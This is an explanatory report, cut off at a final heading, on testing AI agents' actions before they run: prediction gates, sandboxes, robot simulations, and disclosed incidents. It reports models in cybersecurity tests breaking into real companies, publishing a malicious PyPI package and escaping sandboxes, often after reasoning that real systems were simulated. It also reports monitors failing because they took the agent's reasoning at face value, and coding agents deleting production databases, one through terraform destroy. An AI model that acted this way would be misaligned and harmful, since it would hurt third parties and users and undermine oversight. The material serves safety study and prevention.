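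Advisory predictions changed what agents did more often than they made it safer. On digital workflows, agents requested a prediction in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their action after about nine in ten predictions, but the recorded rate of correcting an unsafe action to a safe one was at most 20%. Agents also treated favorable predictions as confirmation. In one run, an agent preparing a compliance report requested a prediction because the filing was irreversible. The predicted risk was zero, the agent filed the report unchanged, and the benchmark recorded an access rule violation.

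### Risks several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, using recorded runs whose later actions were already known. The predictor judged either the proposed action or a later one, up to five steps ahead in digital workflows and two in household tasks. For actions after the proposed one, several models detected substantially fewer of the risky actions and less often identified a rule that the action broke. The decline was not steady, and some models did better again at a later step.

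Overall accuracy hardly fell in some of these cases, because most actions are harmless. If 10 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 90% of the time but misses every risky action.

Effects several steps ahead are hard to predict partly because they depend on what the agent will choose to do. Suppose an agent reads an internal report, drafts a public summary and then publishes a version that contains personal details. While the agent is still reading, the violation depends on a summary it has not yet written. Running only the reading step in a sandbox would not reveal the problem either.

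### Replacing predictions with sandbox results

If poor predictions were the gate's main weakness, giving it accurate results should improve it. Zhao and colleagues tested this on digital workflows by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the current state and applying the available safety rules to the result. In another condition, they inverted the predictions, so the gate received a warning for each action predicted to be safe and an approval for each one predicted to be risky. Each cell again lists safety first.

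| What the gate received | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini-3.7-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no gate) | 76.8 / 83.6 | 69.5 / 88.1 | 64.4 / 85.7 |
| Prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 82.4 / 89.7 | 73.8 / 78.6 |
| Inverted prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 100.0 / 4.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 |

The paper's main discussion covers only Qwen3.5-27B, for which sandbox results were no better than predictions and completion was four points lower with the sandbox. In the appendix, GLM-5.3-Flash showed little difference between the two methods, but for Gemini-3.7-Flash the sandbox raised safety by 10 points over predictions and completion by 1.5. Gemini's own predictions had helped it least, so a sandbox may be most useful where the predictor is weak, though this is only a guess from three models. The results do not support a general conclusion that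 sandbox execution adds nothing.

The inverted predictions produced the highest safety scores, even though the gate then approved the actions predicted to be dangerous. Most actions in a workflow are harmless, so inverting the predictions makes the gate block most actions. The safety score only deducts points for broken rules, and an agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break one. Althoubi's verifier that refuses everything would therefore get a perfect score.

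A blocking gate can therefore raise the safety score by catching bad actions or by stopping work, and the completion score is needed to tell which. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the ordinary binding gate raised safety by 10 points and lowered completion by 8, so part of the safety gain may come from the model doing less. Zhao and colleagues did not include a gate that blocked the same share of actions at random, which would have been a useful control.

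Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanation that accompanied each prediction with irrelevant text. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose to 88.6, while completion fell to 71.9. They take this as evidence that safety gains don't depend on agents using the content of the predictions. But the gate still had the original verdict on whether the action was risky, so it could block dangerous actions. The explanation probably helped the agent find an acceptable alternative after a refusal, which would account for the lower completion without it. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, irrelevant text lowered both scores.

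### Checking a step and checking a task

The agents still violated rules even with sandbox results. Zhao and colleagues do not break down the remaining violations, but a series of approved steps can add up to an unsafe task in several ways.

Small error rates add up over many steps. If each step independently has a 1% chance of an undetected violation, a 20-step task has an 18% chance of containing at least one.

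Some effects of an action appear only when something else happens. In the Python example, a sandbox would show that the new version was installed and the project ran. It would show the damage only if someone also ran the package manager and other services in the copy.

Steps that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. Suppose a company has two backups of a database. An agent deletes the older one to save space, and ten steps later deletes the newer one for the same reason. A rule that lets the agent delete backups allows both deletions. A rule that at least one backup must remain would forbid the second, but somebody has to think of that rule and have the gate check the resulting state against it.

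An agent may also propose a blocked action again. In one of the household tasks, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the pour, and the prediction came with a recommendation to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow that object to be switched off, so the agent proposed pouring again. The strip's state had not changed, and the predictor's output described it as still live, but the predicted risk this time was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The gate let the action through, and the run failed both the safety check and the check on the task's goal.

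One remedy is to let the agent finish the whole task in a copy and examine the combined changes before applying them to the real environment. *Cordon* and *TClone* make this possible. The gate can then compare the final state with the request and with rules that apply to the whole task. This works only while the task stays inside the copy.

### Agents with an exact simulator

A correct result is also useless if the agent ignores or misreads it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models an optional tool that executed a proposed action in an exact clone of the environment. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in and playing the puzzle game Sokoban, where a careless push can trap a box permanently. Because the clone behaved just like the original, prediction errors could not explain any failures.

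The models varied widely in how often they used the tool, from 99.6% of runs for Llama-4-Maverick to 20.8% for GPT-5 and 6.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With the tool, average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Llama-4-Maverick, which used it most, dropped from 35% to 27%. Some individual tasks were exceptions. On the frozen lake, for example, GPT-5 rose from 77% to 89%.

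Qian and colleagues found that agents often repeated the same actions, kept replanning without making progress or misinterpreted the simulation's results. Runs with more simulator calls succeeded less often, although this may be partly because agents requested more simulations for hard tasks. Requiring agents to simulate before acting lowered average success further.

These models are no longer current, and newer ones may use a simulator better. The experiment also concerns planning, where the agent decides what to do with the simulation's result. A gate can block an action however the agent interprets the simulation, but the agent still has to understand why the action was blocked in order to find a better one.

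### Robot plans in simulation

Rehearsing actions is more important for robots because their mistakes can break things or injure people. But a kitchen can't be copied the way a disk can, so someone first has to build a simulation of it.

*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) automated this. A robot scans its surroundings, and the software turns the scan into a simulated scene with a 3D object for each thing it recognized. A language model writes a plan, which the software runs in the scene. If a step is impossible, such as opening a refrigerator while the robot's only hand is full, the simulator returns an error. A separate language model compares the state before and after the plan and reports whether the result is correct and safe. The planner gets up to five rounds of feedback.

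On five tasks with blocks and vegetables, each run five times, feedback raised the success rate of GPT-5's plans from 24% to 88%. GPT-5 Mini's rose from 8% to 48% and GPT-5 Nano's from 0% to 12%. In one run, the judge flagged the robot for using a knife within about 0.75 meters of a person. The judge also rejected a block tower because it wrongly treated the tower as belonging inside a box.

Gauthier and colleagues measured success in simulation, not on a physical robot. Parts of the simulation are also closer to predicting an action's effects than to modeling its physics. A language model determines which objects the robot can open or slice, and slicing a pepper only changes a label. A plan can therefore succeed in the simulation even if a real robot would drop the knife.

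*RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulation with real robots. A person demonstrates a task once on one robot. The software rebuilds the scene in a physics simulator, and a coding agent writes a control program, tries it there and revises it after failures. The final program runs on the physical robot without a language model.

They also checked the simulation by replaying the recorded movements of the demonstration. The demonstration had succeeded in reality, so if the simulated gripper missed the apple, something in the scene was wrong. The researchers deliberately introduced such errors to measure their effect. When the simulated table was 2 cm too low, the agent's first cup-stacking program happened to release the cups at the right height. It succeeded in 98% of practice runs, so the agent had nothing to fix. Programs developed with the low table succeeded in only 18% to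 20% of runs in the correct scene, compared with 96% for a program the agent had practiced there.

The replay, together with a comparison of the objects' outlines, flagged 13 of the 16 geometric errors that made a working program fail. These checks could not detect wrong weights or friction, so the researchers varied both during practice. On one task, this raised the success rate with objects three times as heavy from 10% to 100%. The program still failed with a drawer three times as heavy.

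Success had to be defined just as carefully. A program that knocked the carton flat scored 100% when the criterion was "carton on box", but zero when the carton also had to be upright, as in the demonstration.

On physical robots, 223 of 280 trials succeeded. For two of the robots, the researchers recreated each trial's starting positions in the simulator, and the simulated outcome matched the real one in 95% and 90% of trials. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because that robot succeeded in 91% of its real trials, so a simulator that always reported success would have matched almost as often. For the second robot, such a simulator would have matched only 76% of trials, so the simulation was clearly informative.

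The humanoid robot Unitree G1 showed the largest mismatch, succeeding in 84% of simulated runs but only 13 of 40 real trials (33%) on the same four tasks. The simulation kept the robot's lower body fixed, but the real robot's body shifts whenever its arms move. Replaying the demonstration could not have exposed this error, because the demonstration came from a different robot whose base did not move.

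## Cybersecurity tests in which the sandbox was connected to the internet

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but the sandboxes were connected to the internet.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional setting and retrieve secret text, the "flag". Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers, built the environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks,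 to measure what they could do.

### The four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers seven runs by four models, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Claude Opus 4.7 was the model in four of the runs. It was asked to find a user of a fictional company's chat application. After failing to find the flag there, it came across a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that company instead. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded user records and deleted an account.

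Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all apparently belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

In one test, the environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. While searching for it, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system. The model later recognized the company's name and stopped.

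The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a second configuration error kept the abort command from working. During the run, it tried to give up seven more times and also broke into a third party's machine.

Other developers had similar cases in Irregular's environments. Meta confirmed one, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems and stopped when it identified them as real, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that such cases occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so a few short trial runs would probably not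 have revealed the problem.

### Signs that the internet was real

Early on, Mythos 5 noticed that PyPI's registration page had bot protection and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". It added that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable. One step later, it wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. It did not recognize the authorities that had certified the sites' identities, although they were genuine, and it took the date of 2026 as a sign that the environment was staged.

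The model then spent hundreds of steps trying to get an email address and a phone number to register an account, and looked for money to pay for the number. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realized by then that this was no longer an exercise. When the security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 assumed the scanners were scripted actors.

To measure this bias, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received, without the rest of the transcript. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the actual run, the model had clearly interpreted results that way in only three cases, or about 1%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the fresh copies had not read the false statement that there was no internet access. They were also asked directly, whereas the original model often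 didn't address the question.

Anthropic reran the test from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and added evidence that the systems were real. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns with or without the added evidence. It gave up its original route only when Anthropic inserted an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

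Reminding the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped it in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but in 40% when the model had taken three more turns since.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In September, it judged that the models had shown two kinds of misaligned behavior, biased reasoning (reading evidence selectively in favor of continuing) and recklessness (being willing to pursue the task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic considered Mythos 5's conduct the most worrying, but found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It also conceded that its first report had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

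### Checking isolation from outside

An agent's statement that it is in a sandbox can be wrong even after the agent has investigated. The research model used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it had reached was real. A security certificate matched the genuine one, but some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. When Anthropic replayed this investigation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

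Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed it had agreed to take part in the exercise, and attacked it. In reruns, the model engaged the company's system 69% of the time, and a registration record showing a long-established business made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the system that access was not permitted lowered the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read data without changing anything. An operator's note prohibiting access lowered it to zero. The important question for this model was whether it had permission, which it could not have determined by inspecting the network.

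Testers can check isolation more directly by trying to reach an outside address before the agent starts. They have to try from every machine in the environment. The research model reached the internet through its target machines, so a test from the agent's own machine alone might well have found no connection.

The sandbox's outer boundary needs to be tested before the run and monitored while the agent works, because an agent can open a new route out. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

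The monitor should not depend on the agent's account of its situation. Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 run. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning would have hurt in the research model's case, where the monitor detected the harm only because the agent had written about it. A record of connections to public addresses avoids both problems, at least in tests that should have no internet access.

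Anthropic's first search for incidents, which covered 141,006 runs, relied on an AI agent and missed the January incident. Anthropic later checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and then had Claude examine the 9.2 million that were flagged. This later review found all four incidents and no others of similar severity.

### Does an agent act differently when it thinks it is rehearsing?

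If agents behave differently when they think nothing is at stake, a rehearsal may not predict what they will do in live use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined this after an incident in one of its own tests. In July 2026, Mythos 5, which was deliberately given internet access for the test, tried to get malicious code accepted into the software project of a real developer who had nothing to do with the test.

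In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed that run from just before the model submitted the code. They edited the summary the model used as its memory of earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the developer was real and the internet was live. The model then had up to 50 turns to continue, while another program simulated the outside world. Separately, the researchers asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was in scope.

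After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

Mythos 5's behavior in a test would have been a good guide to its behavior on real systems, because evidence that the stakes were real changed what it said when questioned but not what it did. However, the model resumed in the middle of an attack it had already planned, which may have made stopping harder. The experiment was also simulated, and what the model said when questioned may differ from what it assumed while acting.

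The research model behaved differently. Anthropic reran it from the point where it had originally recognized a real company and stopped. With its reasoning unchanged, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original outcome was partly luck. It backed off every time when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. The model's belief about whether the situation was real clearly affected what it did, although inserting a conclusion into a model's reasoning is a much stronger intervention than showing it evidence.

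Anthropic also built a simulated capture-the-flag test whose only solution was out of scope, and ran it 150 times with each model. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model described the setting as fake in some way. These models might hold back if they thought the setting was real, or a model set on finishing the task might call it fake to justify what it does. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because the setting really was fake.

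Suspicion of a test can also make an agent more careful, if it thinks the test concerns its conduct. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of language models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% when it didn't. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obviously staged hazard may be easier both to recognize as a test and to avoid. In *Trilemma* (2026), which studied deception by agents working for different employees, 41 of 140 agents suspected an evaluation. The data ruled out a large effect of suspicion on deception, but not a modest one.

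Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence than bad behavior, because an agent that behaves well may have recognized the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even if the agent says it is in a simulation. Some tests are easier to recognize than others. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulations of GPT-5.2's ordinary use with conventional tests. In the simulations, three measures of test awareness stayed within 2.6 times their rates in real use. The rates were substantially higher in the conventional tests.

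This problem affects predictions of what an agent will choose to do, but not sandbox checks of a fixed command. `rm -r build` deletes the same files in a faithful copy of the environment as in the original, whatever the agent believes.

### Changes after the incidents

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests when it found the first signs of internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behavior in the recorded incidents, but it built them after those incidents,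 so this is not an independent test.

Outside testers who use its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards must now verify that the sandbox is isolated before every evaluation. Prompts must state what is in scope and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone leaves a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would be false in that case, and may lead the agent to conclude that whatever it reaches is simulated.

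Testers must also confirm that each exercise can be solved. In three of the four incidents, the model went outside the test environment only after it had lost its target or failed to find the flag on it. Giving the agent a way to stop also helps, as it did in Matter's experiments with software setup. When Anthropic reran the research model and allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down.

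Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and expanded its review of model actions. It plans to check fictional company names repeatedly, because someone can register a matching web address after the first check. The UK AI Security Institute also strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring.

Anthropic also changed its training. It had omitted from Mythos 5's final training a set of exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now considers the omission a mistake and has expanded the set. In simulated tasks that a model could not complete without probing or crossing the sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

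## Terraform and the DataTalks.Club deletion: a dry run against the wrong record

Rehearsing a change on a full copy of a company's servers, networks and databases is expensive. Many of the tools that manage such systems offer a dry run instead. HashiCorp's Terraform is the most widely used of these tools. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) puts its market share at 62%. In February 2026, Claude Code used Terraform to delete the live database of an online course platform, although a dry run could have shown beforehand that the database would be deleted.

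### How Terraform makes a plan

Engineers using Terraform write configuration files that describe the infrastructure they want, such as one web server and one database. Terraform keeps a state file that links each entry in the configuration to a real object. In an example from HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, the entry "foo" corresponds to the server with the ID `i-abcd1234`. Early prototypes used tags on the real objects instead of a state file, but some kinds of objects don't support tags.

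The command `terraform plan` is the dry run. As HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains, it works in three steps:

1. It looks up the current condition of the objects in the state file.
2. It compares them with the configuration.
3. It lists the changes that would make the real objects match the configuration.

Another command, `terraform apply`, carries out the changes. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, the command normally makes a new plan, displays it and waits for the user's approval, but the `-auto-approve` option skips the approval step. `terraform destroy` deletes every resource recorded in the state file.

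Suppose a web server and a database are running, and the state file lists both. An engineer adds a storage bucket to the configuration. The plan then ends with this line:

`Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.`

If she runs the same command on a new laptop and forgets to bring the state file, the line changes:

`Plan: 3 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.`

The server and the database are still running, but Terraform doesn't look them up because it has no record of them. If she applies this plan, Terraform will try to create a second server and database along with the bucket, and record whatever it creates in a new state file. The effect of a later `terraform destroy` depends on which state file is in the folder.

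| State file in the folder | Objects that `terraform destroy` deletes |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| New file from the laptop | The duplicate server, the duplicate database and the bucket |
| Original file | The live server and the live database |

### The deletion on February 26, 2026

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, whose free courses have attracted more than 100,000 people. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes moving a second website, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Claude advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he added the new site to the Terraform project that already managed the course platform. This let the two share a private network, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

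Grigorev was using a new computer, and the state file was still on his old one. At about 10 p.m., Claude ran `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. Grigorev saw a long list of resources being created, stopped the agent and asked why. Claude explained that Terraform had no record of any existing infrastructure. By then, Terraform had created some duplicates.

Grigorev had Claude identify the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from the old computer, including the original state file, and pointed Claude to the archive so it could compare the new resources with the old ones. Claude unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the original, and Grigorev didn't notice.

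Claude then reported that it could not finish the cleanup this way and would run `terraform destroy`. Claude wrote that since Terraform had created the resources, "destroying them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler than through AWS CLI". Grigorev found this logical and let Claude continue. At about 11 p.m., the command deleted the platform's database, private network, server cluster and load balancers.

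The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev expected to restore it from that morning's automated snapshot, but the deletion had removed the snapshots too. He upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud costs, and Amazon replied within about 40 minutes. Its staff found a snapshot that was not visible in his account. They restored the database from it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes the recovered data as lost.

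### Which plans anyone read

The first plan showed that something was wrong. Grigorev writes that he let Claude run it instead of reviewing it himself. In an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled Claude telling him that it needed to create a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. He recognized the problem quickly, but the apply had already started because he had set Claude Code to act without asking permission.

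Neither account mentions anyone reading a plan before the destroy command. Terraform computes a plan for that command and normally waits for confirmation before carrying it out. Grigorev's timeline attributes the deletion to an "auto-approve" command, which would have skipped the confirmation. The plan may have appeared in the agent's terminal, but Grigorev doesn't report that either he or Claude examined it.

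If Claude had instead run `terraform plan -destroy`, which only previews the deletion, the preview would have listed the live database. It probably would not have listed the automated snapshots, because Amazon created them and Terraform did not manage them as separate objects. But seeing the database in the list should have been enough reason to stop the cleanup.

Some retellings are imprecise about these points. Financial Express' *‘Prompt like a 6-year-old’* reports that Grigorev bypassed Terraform's previews and gave the instruction that led to the deletion. By his own account, there was a preview before the first apply, and the agent proposed the destroy command. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, traces the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the destroy command became dangerous only when the original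 state file was restored. With the laptop's new state file in place, the command would have removed only what that file listed. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* calls the original file outdated. It was old, but it still identified the production system accurately enough for Terraform to delete it.

### The argument for destroying through Terraform

Claude was right that Terraform had created the duplicates. But Terraform had also created the production system, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything the current state file lists. Grigorev teaches Terraform and still accepted the argument, because he didn't know that the state file had changed.

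Self-critique had a reasonable chance of catching this, because Claude had unpacked the archive and the evidence was probably in its context. The plan would have exposed the error even if both Claude and Grigorev had forgotten about the archive. Software could also have compared the plan with Claude's earlier list of duplicates and blocked the deletion of anything not on the list.

Grigorev had asked for something similar. In the interview, he recalled telling Claude to leave production alone, delete only the new resources and show him the list first. He doesn't mention receiving such a list for the destroy command, and no software enforced the instruction.

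### Safeguards after the deletion

Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He also moved the state file to S3, Amazon's online storage service, so that changing computers can't leave Terraform without a record.

If the state file had been in S3 from the start, Terraform would not have created the duplicates, and there would have been nothing to clean up. But storing the file there doesn't limit what a later `terraform destroy` can delete, so Grigorev also turned on deletion protection for the database in both Terraform and AWS. The AWS setting is stronger because it also blocks deletion requests from other tools. He acknowledges that someone with sufficient access can still turn both off, but that takes an extra deliberate step.

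He now keeps backups in S3 that do not depend on Terraform or the database. Every night, a program restores the latest automated backup into a new database, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to confirm the data can be read. Before the incident, he had assumed the backups would work but had not tested the whole recovery.

The new website now has its own Terraform project, though in the same AWS account. Grigorev told Rootly that capable agents often get around a blocked command, and that giving them no access to production is better protection. He considers separate accounts excessive for a project he runs alone, but would use them with a larger team.

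### What a plan leaves out

A Terraform plan is based on the real environment, but it covers only part of it. Yang and colleagues explain that the cloud has no central record of all its resources, so a program can look up a server's condition only if it already has a record that the server exists. If someone creates a server through Amazon's website, Terraform won't include it in the plan.

The plan does show changes to a recorded object, but it may propose undoing them. Suppose an engineer doubles a server's memory during an outage and doesn't update the configuration. The next plan will propose restoring the old size, and applying it could bring the outage back. Yang and colleagues built NSync, which reads the cloud's log of requests, infers what people changed with other tools, and updates the configuration to match. In 372 test cases, it succeeded within three attempts 97% of the time,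 compared with 71% for a standard Claude agent.

A bug in Terraform can also make the state file wrong. IBM's *v1.1.0/v1.1.1 Bug* describes two versions that could report a successful apply while saving an empty state file. Even with a correct state file, Terraform may lack permission to read the real objects. HashiCorp's *Running a Terraform code on HCP Terraform Enterprise* describes plans that, for this reason, proposed creating resources that already existed. Operators of large systems sometimes turn off the lookup with `-refresh=false` to save time, so Terraform uses the values it saved earlier.

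### Templates that pass static checks but fail to deploy

A plan can list the intended changes correctly and still fail during execution. For example, mbolek reported in *Terraform apply fails on: 409 Conflict* that an apply failed because Terraform tried to create an object whose name was already in use.

*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how many errors remain after checks that never contact the cloud. Six language models wrote templates for 153 tasks in CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform. Software checked each template's format, checked its resources and settings against a schema, then deployed it in an isolated AWS account and removed everything afterwards. Of the templates that passed the format and schema checks, 42.7% failed on deployment.

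The most common error, 14.7% of the total, was a missing value, often for a login key or a network. The model seemed to write templates as if these already existed. A template can also name a machine image that Amazon no longer offers. The name is in the right format, so a schema check accepts it, but the server can't start.

After each failure, the software reported which stage had failed and, if the problem persisted, gave the model the full error message. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which a template deployed successfully.

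| Attempts allowed | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7% | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| 5 | 42.9% | 64.9% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 54.6% | 91.6% | 70.7% |
| 15 | 55.2% | 95.5% | 74.8% |

Most of the improvement came after the models received full error messages. When a cloud engineer also gave explicit corrections, all six models passed 90% within 25 attempts. These models are old, and current ones would probably need fewer attempts.

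Zhang and colleagues did not test a dry run, so the 42.7% is not the failure rate of a Terraform plan. A dry run might have caught some of the errors by looking up live objects. On the other hand, their account started empty, so the test could not reveal conflicts with a system that was already running.

Successful deployment was also weak evidence that a template was suitable. For each of 51 sampled tasks, a cloud engineer specified the resources and settings that the template should contain. On average, only 25.2% of the final templates contained them all. Zhang and colleagues also ran a security scanner on the deployable templates. Of the templates covered by the scanner's rules, 8.4% passed every applicable rule.

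### Changes between the plan and the apply

Even an accurate plan can become outdated before anyone applies it. Suppose an engineer reviews a plan, and a colleague then changes the configuration. If the engineer runs `terraform apply`, Terraform makes a new plan, which may include changes she hasn't reviewed. Normally she can read the new plan before approving it, but with `-auto-approve`, Terraform applies it without asking her.

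She can avoid this by saving the plan with `terraform plan -out=tfplan`, reviewing it, and then running `terraform apply tfplan`, which performs only the changes in the saved plan. Terraform skips the confirmation prompt because passing it a saved plan counts as approval, so an agent that can run both commands still needs to be stopped for approval between them.

Terraform also checks whether the state file has changed since a plan was saved. A reply to kansberry, in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains that each state file has a lineage, an identifier that stays the same across versions, and a serial number that increases with each new version. A saved plan includes both, and Terraform refuses to apply the plan unless both match the latest state file. If the colleague has applied a change in the meantime, the serial number will be higher and Terraform will reject the plan.

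This check could have prevented the DataTalks.Club deletion if Claude had saved a destroy plan while the state file listed only the duplicates. Unpacking the archive then replaced that file with the original, which had been created separately on the old computer and should have had a different lineage. Terraform would therefore have refused the plan. But a destroy plan made after the switch would have passed the check, so somebody would still have had to read it.

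A saved plan gives less protection against changes made with other tools. If the colleague resizes a server through Amazon's website, the state file and its serial number stay the same. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* notes that a saved plan can carry out its approved changes even if the real infrastructure has changed since. Applying the plan soon after saving it and restricting who can change the infrastructure outside Terraform both reduce this risk.

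### Server-side dry runs in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across groups of machines, handles dry runs differently. Users and tools send requests to a central API server, which stores a description of each object that should exist. Programs called controllers then act on those descriptions, for instance by starting an application.

In a server-side dry run, the API server processes the request almost exactly as it would a real one. According to the Kubernetes documentation, it fills in default values, merges the change with the existing object and applies the operator's rules. It then returns the resulting object without storing it. The dry run doesn't rely on a separate state file that could be lost. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018) requires a dry run to return an error if it tries to create an object that already exists, so a dry run would catch the kind of naming conflict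 that stopped mbolek's apply.

The command-line tool `kubectl` also has a client-side dry run, which only prints the object it would send. An agent's report that a dry run succeeded is therefore much stronger evidence if the agent used `--dry-run=server` rather than `--dry-run=client`.

Some of the operator's rules run in separate programs that might change something while checking a request. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the server processes a dry run only if all of these programs declare that they have no such side effects. A dry run also requires the same permission as the real change. Kubernetes permissions alone therefore can't let an agent rehearse changes without also letting it make them, so an operator who wants this needs a gate that lets only dry-run requests through.

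A Kubernetes server-side dry run stops before the controllers act. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, a guide for a Kubernetes add-on, notes that no application starts and the server contacts no external systems. If a request misspells the name of the software package to run, the dry run may accept the request, and the error will appear only when Kubernetes tries to download the package.

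Kubernetes can also detect changes made after the dry run. Each object has a version identifier, which a client can include in the real update. Suppose an agent reads version 41 of an object and rehearses a replacement, but a colleague changes the object before the agent sends the real update. If that update includes the identifier, the server rejects it because version 41 is out of date, whichever tool the colleague used. The check covers only the object being replaced, so if the colleague had instead deleted a database that the application needs, the server would still accept the update.

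## The PocketOS deletion: facts that could have been looked up first

Many interfaces have no dry run, but an agent can usually read the state of a system before changing it. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent skipped that step and deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides reservation and payment software to car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

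### The deletion and the recovery

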